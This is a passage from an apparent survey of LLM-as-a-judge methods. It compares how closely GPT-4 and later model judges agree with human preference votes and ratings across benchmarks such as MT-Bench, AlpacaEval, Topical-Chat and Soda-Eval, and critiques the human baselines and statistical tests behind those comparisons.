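But the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 was right when people changed their minds. The experts had only clicked a button to vote, and then they read GPT-4's argument with no opposing argument to compare it with. A fluent argument for the wrong answer might also have changed some votes. The researchers showed GPT-4's reasoning only to people who disagreed with it, so any change of mind could only increase agreement. A fairer test would also show people who had agreed with GPT-4 an equally well-written argument for the other answer and count how many switched.

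### AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval

A second set of experiments, in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), found much lower agreement between GPT-4 and people. The researchers wanted to replace the paid workers whose preferences developers use to train chatbots. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, tested 34 of them on 25 questions, and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. The workers had to choose between two answers to an instruction and could not call a tie.

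The researchers then compared several judges with the majority vote of three workers. Another worker matched the majority 66% of the time. A pool of 13 simulated annotators, which used different language models and prompts, matched it 65% of the time, and the best single GPT-4 prompt matched it 68% of the time. Random choice would have matched it 50% of the time.

The forced choice explains much of the gap between these figures and Zheng and colleagues' 85%. Without a tie option, people must choose between answers they find about equally good, and those choices are hard for anyone to predict. If GPT-4 and the MT-Bench experts had had to pick a winner in the 484 first-turn comparisons where at least one of them called a tie, and had agreed in half of those, their overall agreement would have been 72%. The same calculation for two people gives 71%.

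*AlpacaEval*, a benchmark built on AlpacaFarm's test questions, repeated the measurement with a more exact human baseline. Four workers judged each of about 650 pairs of answers. The developers compared each worker's choice with the majority of the other three, averaged the results, and did the same for the automatic judges.

| Judge | Agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, *AlpacaEval*'s prompt | 69.2% |
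| One person | 65.7% |
| GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues' prompt | 65.3% |
| Claude | 65.3% |
| A rule that always picks the longer answer | 62.2% |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% |

GPT-4 again did about as well as one person, and slightly better with the right prompt. However, with 650 pairs, a judge's figure could be off by three or four points in either direction. A rule that always picks the longer answer came within seven points of the best GPT-4 judge and within four points of a human. The developers caution that crowd workers often favour style over factual accuracy, so a high score here means that a judge shares the workers' taste, including its weaknesses.

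GPT-4's verdicts also varied less than people's, even when the two matched on average. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a single verdict differed from the majority of three others from the same source. This happened 35% of the time for people and 10% for a single GPT-4 prompt. The difference affected training. When the researchers optimised chatbots ever harder for human preferences, the chatbots improved for a while and then got worse. This decline did not appear with preferences from a single GPT-4 prompt, so a developer would have wrongly concluded that further training was safe. The decline returned when the researchers used the pool of 13 annotators and flipped a quarter of its choices at random.

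Despite the modest agreement on single answers, the simulated judges ranked whole systems much as people did. Across the chatbots and training methods in the study, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.98. The rankings had two mismatches, one of them fairly large. People gave ChatGPT a win rate of 52.9% against a reference model, lower than the 55.1% they gave a small model that the researchers trained on human feedback. The simulated judges gave ChatGPT 61.4%, higher than the 46.8% they gave a small model trained by the same method on simulated feedback.

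### Newer judges on the same votes

The MT-Bench votes are still used to test newer judges. Norman and colleagues ran 21 newer judges on 2,391 comparisons in March and April 2026. Exact match, the agreement rate on comparisons where the human named a winner, ranged from 0.79 to 0.85, and kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. The table shows some of the results, along with the judges' kappa on JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons in which one answer is objectively correct.

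| Judge | Released | MT-Bench exact match | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.848 | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.283 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.836 | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.830 | 0.451 | 0.487 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.832 | 0.451 | 0.309 |
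| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.788 | 0.376 | 0.372 |

Norman and colleagues attribute the large gap between exact match and kappa on MT-Bench to chance agreement, but their own figures suggest that ties also contribute. They put chance agreement at about one third and state that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. With those values, however, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to only about 65% agreement, which is typical of MT-Bench when ties count. The paper also lists the benchmark's possible labels as A, B and tie. Kappa therefore almost certainly includes the human ties that exact match leaves out.

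An independent experiment by Soumik (2026) can be used to estimate how much this matters. It tested five judges on 400 of the MT-Bench votes and counted ties. The paper is also called *Judging the Judges* but is separate from Thakur and colleagues' study. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o agreed with people 65.0% of the time. Soumik's best result, from Gemini 2.5 Flash with a more elaborate prompt, was 71.0% with a kappa of 0.549, which implies chance agreement of about 36%. If chance agreement was the same in Norman and colleagues' data, GPT-4o's kappa of 0.451 there corresponds to 65% agreement, the same rate Soumik measured directly.

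Counting ties lowers GPT-4o's agreement from 83% to 65%, and correcting for chance lowers the 65% to a kappa of 0.45. About half of the 38-point gap that the paper presents as an effect of chance therefore comes from calculating the two measures on different sets of comparisons.

By the same estimate, the 21 judges agreed with people between 60% and 69% of the time, counting ties. The 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 66%, so three years of new models brought little or no visible improvement on this test. The comparison is only approximate, because Norman and colleagues took one verdict per pair of answers instead of showing each judge the pair in both orders. They also used only one prompt and switched off or restricted the newer models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the models might do better in normal use.

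### Why the newer judges score so alike

GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 differ by 0.006 in kappa on MT-Bench, or about nine comparisons out of 2,391, but by almost 0.30 on JudgeBench. Across all 21 judges, kappa spans 13.5 points on MT-Bench and 60.4 points on JudgeBench. The newer models clearly differ in their ability to recognise a correct answer, but this difference barely shows up in their MT-Bench results.

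One possible reason is noise in the human votes. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) counted 2,400 MT-Bench comparisons, of which only 761 had votes from two or more people. For most of the others, the "human" verdict is one person's choice, and a second person might well have chosen differently. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that, in a test on comparisons with exactly two votes, one person's vote predicted the other's only 65.6% of the time. A statistical model that combined the known vote with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts raised this to 71.3%. The test set had only about 60 comparisons, but 65.6% is close to the 63% and 67% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found between two people when ties were counted.

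Noisy votes shrink the differences between judges' scores. If people split 90 to 10 on every question, a judge that sides with the majority ten points more often than another will score only eight points higher against individual votes. But this effect is too small to explain the MT-Bench results by itself. On JudgeBench, the judges' exact match ranged from 0.65 to 0.96, a spread of about 32 points. If their agreement with the majority varied as much on MT-Bench, this much noise would still leave a spread of about 26 points, but the actual spread is six.

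Noise could have a stronger effect if it were concentrated in certain comparisons. People might agree completely on some and split evenly on the rest, where no judge can do better than another. But people agreed 81% of the time when ties were excluded, so they could have split evenly on at most 38% of comparisons. That would shrink a 32-point spread only to about 20 points.

Random variation in the judges' own verdicts is also an unlikely explanation. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that three openly available models often gave inconsistent verdicts on MT-Bench. The most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of comparisons. But Norman and colleagues used a setting that minimises randomness, and when they repeated their MT-Bench runs, Krippendorff's alpha between a judge's repeated verdicts averaged 0.94.

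The judges therefore seem to be similar mostly in how well they predict preferences on these particular questions. Many MT-Bench comparisons pair a strong 2023 chatbot with a weak one, and almost any competent judge will choose the answer that people prefer. A better model can improve little on those comparisons, and when the answers are close, its extra ability may not help it guess one voter's taste. JudgeBench tests a different skill, working out which answer is correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a good result on the 2023 votes is poor evidence that a judge can tell when an answer is wrong.

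## How closely do GPT-4's numerical ratings of dialogue follow human ratings?

In the dialogue studies described here, the Spearman correlation between GPT-4 or GPT-4o ratings and pooled human ratings ranges from 0.22 to 0.73. Where researchers measured a human baseline, a single person's ratings followed the pooled ratings more closely than the model's did, sometimes much more closely.

Scoring a reply is harder than picking the better of two because a number on a scale has no fixed meaning. Two people may both find a reply dull but harmless, yet one rates it 2 out of 5 and the other 3. If they compare it with a livelier reply, they will probably pick the same one despite using the scale differently. Rating a whole conversation also requires deciding how much one serious mistake should count against nine good replies.

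Researchers still want ratings, because a win in a pairwise comparison does not show how good the winner was or what was wrong with the loser. Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) add in *Soda-Eval* that direct ratings give finer detail than pairwise comparisons when two chatbots differ only slightly.

### G-Eval and the Topical-Chat data

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, developed one of the best-known methods for getting scores from GPT-4. It works as follows:

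1. The researcher describes the task and defines one quality with its scale, such as coherence from 1 to 5.
2. The model writes its own evaluation steps from that description. For the coherence of a news summary, these were to find the article's main points, check that the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score.
3. The researcher puts the description, the steps and the text into one prompt, and the model fills in a form with a score.
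4. The researcher averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the model would give it.

The last step deals with two problems. Models often gave one score, such as 3 out of 5, to most texts, and they kept to whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. Many texts therefore tied. The weighted score is

score = Σ *p*(*sᵢ*) × *sᵢ*

where *p*(*sᵢ*) is the probability of the score *sᵢ*. GPT-4 did not reveal its probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues ran each prompt 20 times and used the frequencies. If 12 runs gave a 3, seven gave a 4 and one gave a 2, the result would be 0.60 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.05 × 2 = 3.3.

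The method was tested on Topical-Chat, a dataset in which people had rated individual replies from dialogue systems that draw on background knowledge. The table shows each metric's Spearman correlation (rho) with the human ratings. UniEval is a smaller model trained to evaluate text, and ROUGE-L counts word overlap with a reference reply.

| Quality | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | UniEval | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
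| Naturalness | 0.565 | 0.539 | 0.330 | 0.146 |
| Coherence | 0.605 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.203 |
| Engagingness | 0.631 | 0.691 | 0.430 | 0.300 |
| Groundedness in the facts supplied | 0.551 | 0.567 | 0.453 | 0.327 |
| Average | 0.588 | 0.585 | 0.417 | 0.244 |

GPT-4's ratings followed human ratings far more closely than word-overlap metrics did, but no more closely than GPT-3.5's, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that the dataset was relatively easy. GPT-4's lead over UniEval depends on the measure. On Pearson's *r*, GPT-4 averaged 0.575 and UniEval 0.552, but UniEval was slightly ahead on coherence and clearly ahead on groundedness.

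### Much lower correlations in JUDGE-BENCH

A later study found much weaker agreement on data from the same source. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-rated items, and tested 11 models on it. Four of the datasets contain graded ratings of dialogue. The table gives GPT-4o's rho with the pooled human rating, next to the rho of a single human rater.

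| Dataset | Qualities rated | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 1 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Switchboard | 1 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Topical Chat | 4 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Persona Chat | 4 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

For Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, raters judged from 1 to 5 how plausible it was that the last line belonged to the dialogue. GPT-4o's agreement with the human ratings was fairly close to a single person's. Its agreement was far below a person's on the qualities rated in Topical Chat and Persona Chat, where many of the correlations were too weak to distinguish from chance. On the two Topical Chat qualities with categorical labels, GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.05, compared with 0.58 for a single person.

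GPT-4o's 0.26 on Topical Chat is less than half of the 0.588 that Liu and colleagues reported for GPT-4. The two averages may cover different qualities, and the studies used different models and prompts. Bavaresco and colleagues gave the models the human annotators' instructions, where available, and told the models not to explain their answers.

The prompt alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. In Liu and colleagues' test on news summaries, GPT-4's rho fell only from 0.514 to 0.502 without the probability weighting and to 0.500 without the generated steps. Bavaresco and colleagues tried asking for reasoning, adding examples and rewording the prompts, but none of these brought a systematic improvement. The cause of the gap remains unclear, so the G-Eval figure is a poor guide to what GPT-4 models achieve on dialogue in general.

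### Overall scores and individual faults

GPT-4 did better in *Soda-Eval*, which uses conversations that GPT-3.5 wrote. GPT-4 rated more than 120,000 replies in 10,000 conversations, listing any faults in each reply before giving it an overall score from 1 to 5.

To check the scores, Mendonça and colleagues had five people rate 100 of the replies. GPT-4's rho with their average rating was 0.73, compared with 0.75 for the typical annotator. As with the MT-Bench majority votes, each person's own ratings counted towards the average. On this sample, GPT-4 therefore predicted the group's opinion about as well as one person did.

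The annotators then read GPT-4's list of faults, without its score, and could change their ratings. GPT-4's correlation with the average rose to 0.82, and the annotators' rose to 0.86. Most changes lowered the rating. The annotators may have noticed real faults they had missed, but the list may also have swayed them, as GPT-4's written reasons may have swayed the MT-Bench experts.

In a separate check on 200 replies, annotators considered GPT-4's fault-finding correct 86% of the time on average, but they did not agree closely with one another (average kappa 0.36).

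An earlier study, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023), tested how well a model could find faults in real conversations between students and four chatbots. It used GPT-3.5 as the judge, so its results do not apply directly to GPT-4. Two rounds of annotators had labelled 1,634 replies from 108 conversations for nine behaviours, and GPT-3.5 decided whether each behaviour was present.

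The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases that a judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct. If 100 replies contain a fault and a judge flags 100 replies, 40 of them correctly, its F1 is 40%.

| Behaviour | GPT-3.5 | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| States an incorrect fact | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Goes off topic | 40.6% | 54.3% |
| Contradicts common sense | 34.9% | 55.6% |
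| Repeats earlier information | 32.9% | 58.7% |
| Lacks empathy | 26.6% | 51.5% |
| Ignores what the user said | 24.9% | 61.6% |
| Contradicts itself | 20.7% | 44.3% |
| Shows empathy | 19.3% | 69.7% |
| Contradicts the user | 18.6% | 48.8% |

GPT-3.5 agreed with human labels much less than a second annotator did on every behaviour. It flagged 696 replies for ignoring the user, while people flagged about 170. Together with the F1 score, these counts imply that roughly 110 of its flags were correct and almost 600 were false alarms. It also labelled only 146 replies as empathetic, while people labelled 618.

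Finch and colleagues examined the reasoning behind GPT-3.5's errors. The largest group, 23%, showed a poor grasp of human experience. Another 14% overlooked something from earlier in the conversation, and 8% got the order of events wrong. A judge that reads only one question and one answer has little chance to make the last two kinds of mistake.

### Generous scores, repeated consistently

A judge can put replies in roughly the right order and still score them all too high. Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023) checked GPT-4 for this in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* by comparing its judgements with more than 20,000 human ones. The texts were documents, continuations and summaries from an application powered by GPT-4, so the study covers open-ended writing, not dialogue. Three annotators assessed each of about 7,300 texts. They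 used a scale of 0 to 2 to score how natural the language sounded, how good the content was and how well the text carried out the task. They also judged whether each text contained harmful content or invented facts, answering yes or no.

GPT-4 gave the top score in most cases, even when human annotators disagreed or gave lower scores. In Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, the annotators disagreed in about 26% of cases, and GPT-4 almost never gave those a 0 or a 1. The pattern was similar in Japanese and Czech.

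Agreement also varied by language. Hada and colleagues measured it with a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each label according to how common the label is. The weighted F1 between GPT-4 and the annotators' majority was 0.97 in English, 0.83 in Chinese, 0.82 in Czech and 0.78 in Japanese. Among the annotators, it was 0.98, 0.89, 0.89 and 0.91, respectively.

The abstract recommends particular caution with low-resource languages, meaning those with little text for training models, but the study did not test any language that is truly short of data. The abstract counts eight languages, although the paper lists nine. Six of the nine, including Japanese and Chinese, belong to the best-resourced class, and Czech, Italian and Brazilian Portuguese belong to the next one. The results show that GPT-4's ratings could be too generous even in major languages, but they don't show how much worse the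 problem would be in smaller ones.

Another test suggests that GPT-4 sometimes overlooked bad writing. Hada and colleagues shuffled 10% of the words in each text and asked GPT-4 to rate again how natural the language sounded. Its scores did not fall for Chinese and Japanese documents written from a short prompt. This may be partly because both languages have a fairly flexible word order.

It is hard to judge how much more lenient GPT-4 is than people, because people also rated most of the texts highly. When three annotators give three different scores, there is also no clear human score to compare with GPT-4's.

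Running a lenient judge again does not reveal its leniency. GPT-4 gave the same score and justification in all five runs of Hada and colleagues' consistency check. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found a similar pattern in two small models that researchers can run on their own computers. Nine people and the two models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each model scored every answer three times.

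| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson's *r* with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |
| Mean absolute error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |

Llama was the more consistent of the two but the less accurate. Its ratings were 23 points too high on average, and subtracting 23 from each would not raise the correlation.

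The answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, so the judges might do better on ordinary chatbot replies. The human annotators also agreed with each other far more than in the dialogue studies, with an average correlation of 0.967 between two annotators, perhaps because many of the answers failed in obvious ways.

### How the choice of scale changes the scores

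Researchers often choose between 5-point, 10-point and 100-point rating scales out of habit. If a judge's assessment of each answer were fixed, the choice would hardly matter, because a 4 out of 5 would become an 8 out of 10 or an 80 out of 100.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from 12 graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o. All of them scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The study measured agreement using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 if two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher than the other.

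| | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items, average of six judges | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| All items, GPT-4o alone | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| MT-Bench items, average of six judges | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale because it gave the highest agreement overall. The evidence for using it on chatbot answers is weaker, because the 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench, and 25 items are too few to establish which scale is better.

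Agreement varied more between types of task than between scales. The high overall figures come mainly from questions with clearer answers, such as whether a sentence is toxic or whether two sentences mean the same thing. On MT-Bench, the judges' average score differed from the human average by at most 9% of the scale's length, but the ICC was only about 0.5. This can happen when most answers get similar scores, because the average error can then be small even if the judges can't tell the better answers from the worse.

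Unusual scales can have a stronger effect. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 scales and converted the results to a range of 0 to 100. The scores differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale in 14.2% of cases, although some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. The share averaged 19.9% for tasks that call for judgement, such as rating a piece of writing, and 11.8% for tasks with a checkable answer.

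The main cause seems to be a preference for familiar numbers. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum in 79% of cases. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100. On mathematics questions, telling it to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer cut the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 65% to 3%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, the share fell only from 97% to 72%.

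Scores differ between common scales too, not only on unusual ones such as 6.2 to 7.2. GPT-5-mini's average score on Arena-Hard was 97.4 with the 0–5 scale and 93.3 with the 0–10 scale. A chatbot's score could therefore drop four points between two reports only because the second used a different scale. Kim and colleagues collected no human ratings, so their results show that scores vary with the scale but not which scale is most accurate.

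### Which qualities judges track well

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) shows how much the agreement between model and human ratings depends on the quality being rated. It compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with three human annotators on 242 customer-service conversations with voice agents, 122 about telecoms and 120 about retail. The models and annotators scored whole conversations, unlike those in most of the dialogue studies above. The table gives average scores for the telecoms conversations, and its human figures come from one annotator.

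| Measure | Person | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for confirmation when needed | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.995 |
| Efficient use of turns | 0.875 | 0.963 | 0.985 |
| User experience | 0.220 | 0.440 | 0.429 |
| Reaching the goal after a speech-recognition error | 0.051 | 0.270 | 0.317 |
| Safety in irreversible actions | 0.993 | 0.199 | 0.186 |
| Safety recall | 0.860 | 0.187 | 0.204 |

The judges came close to the annotator on efficiency and confirmations. They gave about twice the human score for user experience and at least five times for reaching the goal after an error. They scored lower than the annotator on safety, and Singh and colleagues conclude that people recorded far more safety events than either judge. The other two annotators also gave high safety scores. In retail, the judges' safety scores were also lower than the human scores, but the gap was much smaller.

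Singh and colleagues trace much of the gap to cases such as a locked SIM card, where the safe action is to transfer the customer to a human agent. The judges sometimes credited the voice agent for the transfer and sometimes penalised it for not finishing the task, so they may have noticed at least some of the dangerous moments. Clearer instructions might therefore narrow the gap.

The comparison uses averages, so it does not show whether a judge and a person agreed on any one conversation. Some of the other annotators' recall scores also exceed 1, which should be impossible for a share of events.

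GPT-4's ratings appear to follow human ratings most closely for coherence, at least when coherence means that a reply fits what came before. On Switchboard, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was within 0.14 of a single person's, and on Topical-Chat, GPT-4's correlation was 0.605. Contradictions with something said many turns earlier appear harder to detect, although the direct evidence for this comes from GPT-3.5.

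The studies conflict on engagement. In the G-Eval experiment, GPT-4 matched human ratings more closely on engagement than on any other quality. But Bavaresco and colleagues found low correlations for every model they tested, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 rated the experience of voice-agent users far too highly. A judge model's engagement scores therefore need to be checked against human ratings of the same kind of conversation before a researcher relies on them.

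There is little direct evidence on how closely GPT-4's ratings of relevance follow human ratings, and relevance has become less useful for telling chatbots apart. Mendonça and colleagues read 100 of the GPT-3.5 conversations and found almost no irrelevant replies, whereas annotators had found them in 48% of replies from chatbots built before 2022.

Among the four Topical-Chat qualities, GPT-4's correlation with human ratings was lowest for factual grounding. GPT-4 agreed closely with Hada and colleagues' annotators about invented facts, with a weighted F1 of 0.96, but that score is little evidence that it can catch invented facts if nearly all the texts had none.

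## How well can any judge agree when people disagree with one another?

The more people disagree about an answer, the less any judge can agree with them, because one verdict cannot match two opposite votes. An agreement rate of 70% may therefore be excellent for one task and poor for another. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench was impressive only because two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Every judge's agreement rate needs a human baseline for comparison, but researchers often calculate that baseline in a way that favours the judge.

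### Comparing like with like

Suppose a question has two possible verdicts, and each person independently has an 80% chance of giving the majority verdict. The table shows how often a person and two judges would each agree with other people.

| Compared with | A person | A judge as accurate as one person | A judge that always gives the prevailing verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other person | 68% | 68% | 80% |
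| The majority of three other people | 74% | 74% | 90% |

If each person gives the prevailing verdict 80% of the time, two people agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, when both give that verdict or both miss it. The majority of three people is easier to agree with than a single person because two people can outvote one who misses the prevailing verdict, so the majority gives it 90% of the time.

Many studies measure how often the judge agrees with the majority vote, but measure only how often people agree with each other. Here, the judge would score 74% and people 68%, so a judge no better than a person would seem six points ahead. If the majority vote came from five people, the same judge would score 77%.

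Counting a person's own vote as part of the majority, as Zheng and colleagues did, has the opposite effect. Each member of a panel of three would then match the majority 84% of the time, and the same judge would seem ten points behind. A fair baseline compares each person's verdict only with those of the others, as *AlpacaEval* did.

A judge can appear to agree with a majority of experts far more than the experts agree with one another. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of teams of language-model agents, an automated judge and four experts checked the agents' reasoning for invented values. Agreement was 0.707 between the judge and the experts' majority, but only 0.398 among the experts. The paper acknowledges that majority voting smooths out individual variation, but still takes the result as support for the judge.

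In the example above, pooling would explain roughly 40% of the gap, assuming that both figures are kappas, the two labels are equally common and the experts' errors are independent. Under those assumptions, one expert would reach about 0.52 against the majority of three others, which is still lower than the judge's figure.

Another fair method is to compare judges with individual annotators instead of pooled votes, as Han and colleagues did. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.801. GPT-4.1 scored 0.792 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.806, so both agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. But the task was to check answers against a reference, which leaves much less room for taste than judging open-ended chat.

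### Does matching the majority make a judge better than a person?

Even against a fair baseline, a judge may match the majority more often than a typical person does. This would show that the judge is better than a human annotator only if the majority is the best guide to the right verdict, all mistakes matter equally, and the judge is replacing one person.

The majority is a good guide if people disagree because they make random mistakes, but it is less useful if they want different things. If 60% of users prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer short ones, a judge that always chooses detail will match every majority vote but choose the wrong answer for 40% of users. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, simulated two groups of annotators with different correct answers. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed their test for replacing a human annotator, even though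 it did not represent the smaller group.

Some mistakes may also matter more than others. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find flawed items in BLiMP, a grammar benchmark made up of paired sentences.

| | Agreement with the majority of other people | Share of flawed pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
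| Five people | 93.4% | – |
| Language models | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% |

The models agreed with the majority more often than a panel of five people did, but they found far fewer flawed pairs than one person did. Only 5.5% of the pairs were flawed, so a model that accepted every pair would have agreed with the majority about 94.5% of the time. However, only 16% of the pairs that the single person flagged were flawed. People would be more useful for finding pairs to check again, while a model would raise fewer false alarms. The study concerns grammar, but the same problem could arise in chat if a judge must catch a rare dangerous answer.

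The third assumption fails when the judge replaces a whole panel. In the earlier example, each person gives the prevailing verdict 80% of the time, and the majority of three people gives it 90% of the time. A judge that gave it 85% of the time would be better than any one person but worse than the majority of three.

### Disputed answers and the matched gap

*Beyond correlation* (2024), by Elangovan and colleagues, argues that an overall correlation with human labels can conceal important errors by a judge. It recommends reporting results separately for answers people agree on and answers they disagree on. On disputed answers, judges can appear to outperform people.

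*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* tested how much of this advantage survives a fair comparison. The data were software texts, not chatbot answers: summaries of computer code, commit messages (short notes that describe a change to a program) and code snippets that people had rated for readability. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and used the median human rating as the pooled label. It then calculated two gaps:

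raw gap = agreement among people − judge's agreement with the pooled label

matched gap = held-out person's agreement with the other people's pooled label − judge's agreement with the pooled label

A positive gap means that people are ahead. The table shows some of the results, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Judge and quality rated | Among people | Held-out person | Judge | Raw gap | Matched gap |
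|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, how well a commit message explains why the code changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| GPT-4, how well it describes what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | +0.16 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4-turbo, content of Java code summaries | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | +0.23 | +0.26 |
| Mistral Large, code readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.05 | +0.12 |

GPT-4 and Mistral Large each seemed to do better than people on one quality, but both did worse when the held-out person was also compared with a pooled label. Mistral Large's deficit was not statistically significant. People were also slightly ahead of GPT-4, by 0.04, when its ratings of explanations were compared with those of individual raters instead of a pooled label.

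For half of the messages, people's ratings of those explanations differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4. On this half, GPT-4's alpha was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among people. GPT-4's lead over a held-out person, who reached 0.57, was smaller (0.06) and not statistically significant.

Even with a fair baseline, the choice of disputed items can give a judge a false advantage. Suppose a researcher selects only the summaries to which Anna, Ben and Carla gave three different scores. This selection guarantees that the three agree poorly on those summaries. David's scores played no part in it, so he may look like a better rater than the other three even if all four are equally good. A language-model judge can gain the same advantage when its scores aren't used to select the items.

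The study tested this by treating a human rater as the judge. On summaries where all three raters disagreed about the content, GPT-4-turbo had led the held-out person by 0.43 in both Java and Python. The researchers then held out one rater, selected summaries on which the other two disagreed, and scored the held-out rater as the judge. The human judge led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. GPT-4-turbo's earlier lead is therefore no evidence that it understood disputed summaries better than people did.

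Newer models did not change the overall result. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each agreed with the pooled label more closely than the original judges did in at most four of nine comparisons. These gaps may differ in size for chatbot answers, but pooling and selection can distort comparisons on any subject.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

A fair baseline still leaves a researcher to decide how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a formal test for deciding whether a judge can replace a human annotator. It works as follows:

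1. At least three people and the judge label the same sample of items. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 items were usually enough.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, item by item, how closely that person and the judge match the remaining people. For categories, this is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label. For scores, it is the typical distance from theirs.
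3. The researcher calculates how often the judge did at least as well as the person left out, and how often the person did at least as well as the judge. Equal results count for both.
4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's rate is reliably higher than the person's rate minus a cost allowance, *ε*. If it is, the judge wins against that person.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person, corrects for the number of tests and counts the wins. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

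Because a judge is cheaper than a person, the allowance lets a researcher accept slightly worse labels. Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose that, on 100 items, the judge matches the others better than Anna does on 15, Anna does better on 20, and they do equally well on 65. The judge's rate is 0.80 and Anna's is 0.85. If *d̄* is the average difference, *s* its standard deviation and *n* the number of items, the test statistic is

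*t* = (*d̄* − *ε*) / (*s*/√*n*)

With *d̄* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.59, *t* is −2.5 for an allowance of 0.2 and −0.8 for an allowance of 0.1. The judge wins if *t* is below about −1.7, before the correction for several tests, so it wins only with the larger allowance. The judge can therefore win even when it is slightly worse than Anna, as it was in this example.

GPT-4o passed on six of ten datasets when it received instructions but no examples:

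| Task | Allowance | Share of people it won against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing of climate news | 0.15 | 100% | Pass |
| Opinions on aspects of restaurants | 0.10 | 90% | Pass |
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 0.10 | 90% | Pass |
| Emotional support from chatbots for queer youth | 0.20 | 75% | Pass |
| Quality of prompts | 0.15 | 69% | Pass |
| Relationship between two words | 0.10 | 50% | Pass |
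| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 0.10 | 20% | Fail |
| Chatbot conversations from MT-Bench | 0.20 | 0% | Fail |
| Quality of summaries | 0.20 | 0% | Fail |
| Features of skin lesions | 0.15 | 0% | Fail |

The two chatbot datasets gave opposite results. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the experts' majority 68% of the time and did at least as well as the left-out expert on 77% of items, but it did not win against any of the three experts. This is weak evidence that it was a worse judge than they were, because each conversation had only about two expert votes. Leaving one expert out usually left just one other to compare against. For this reason, Calderon and colleagues advise against using only two annotators.

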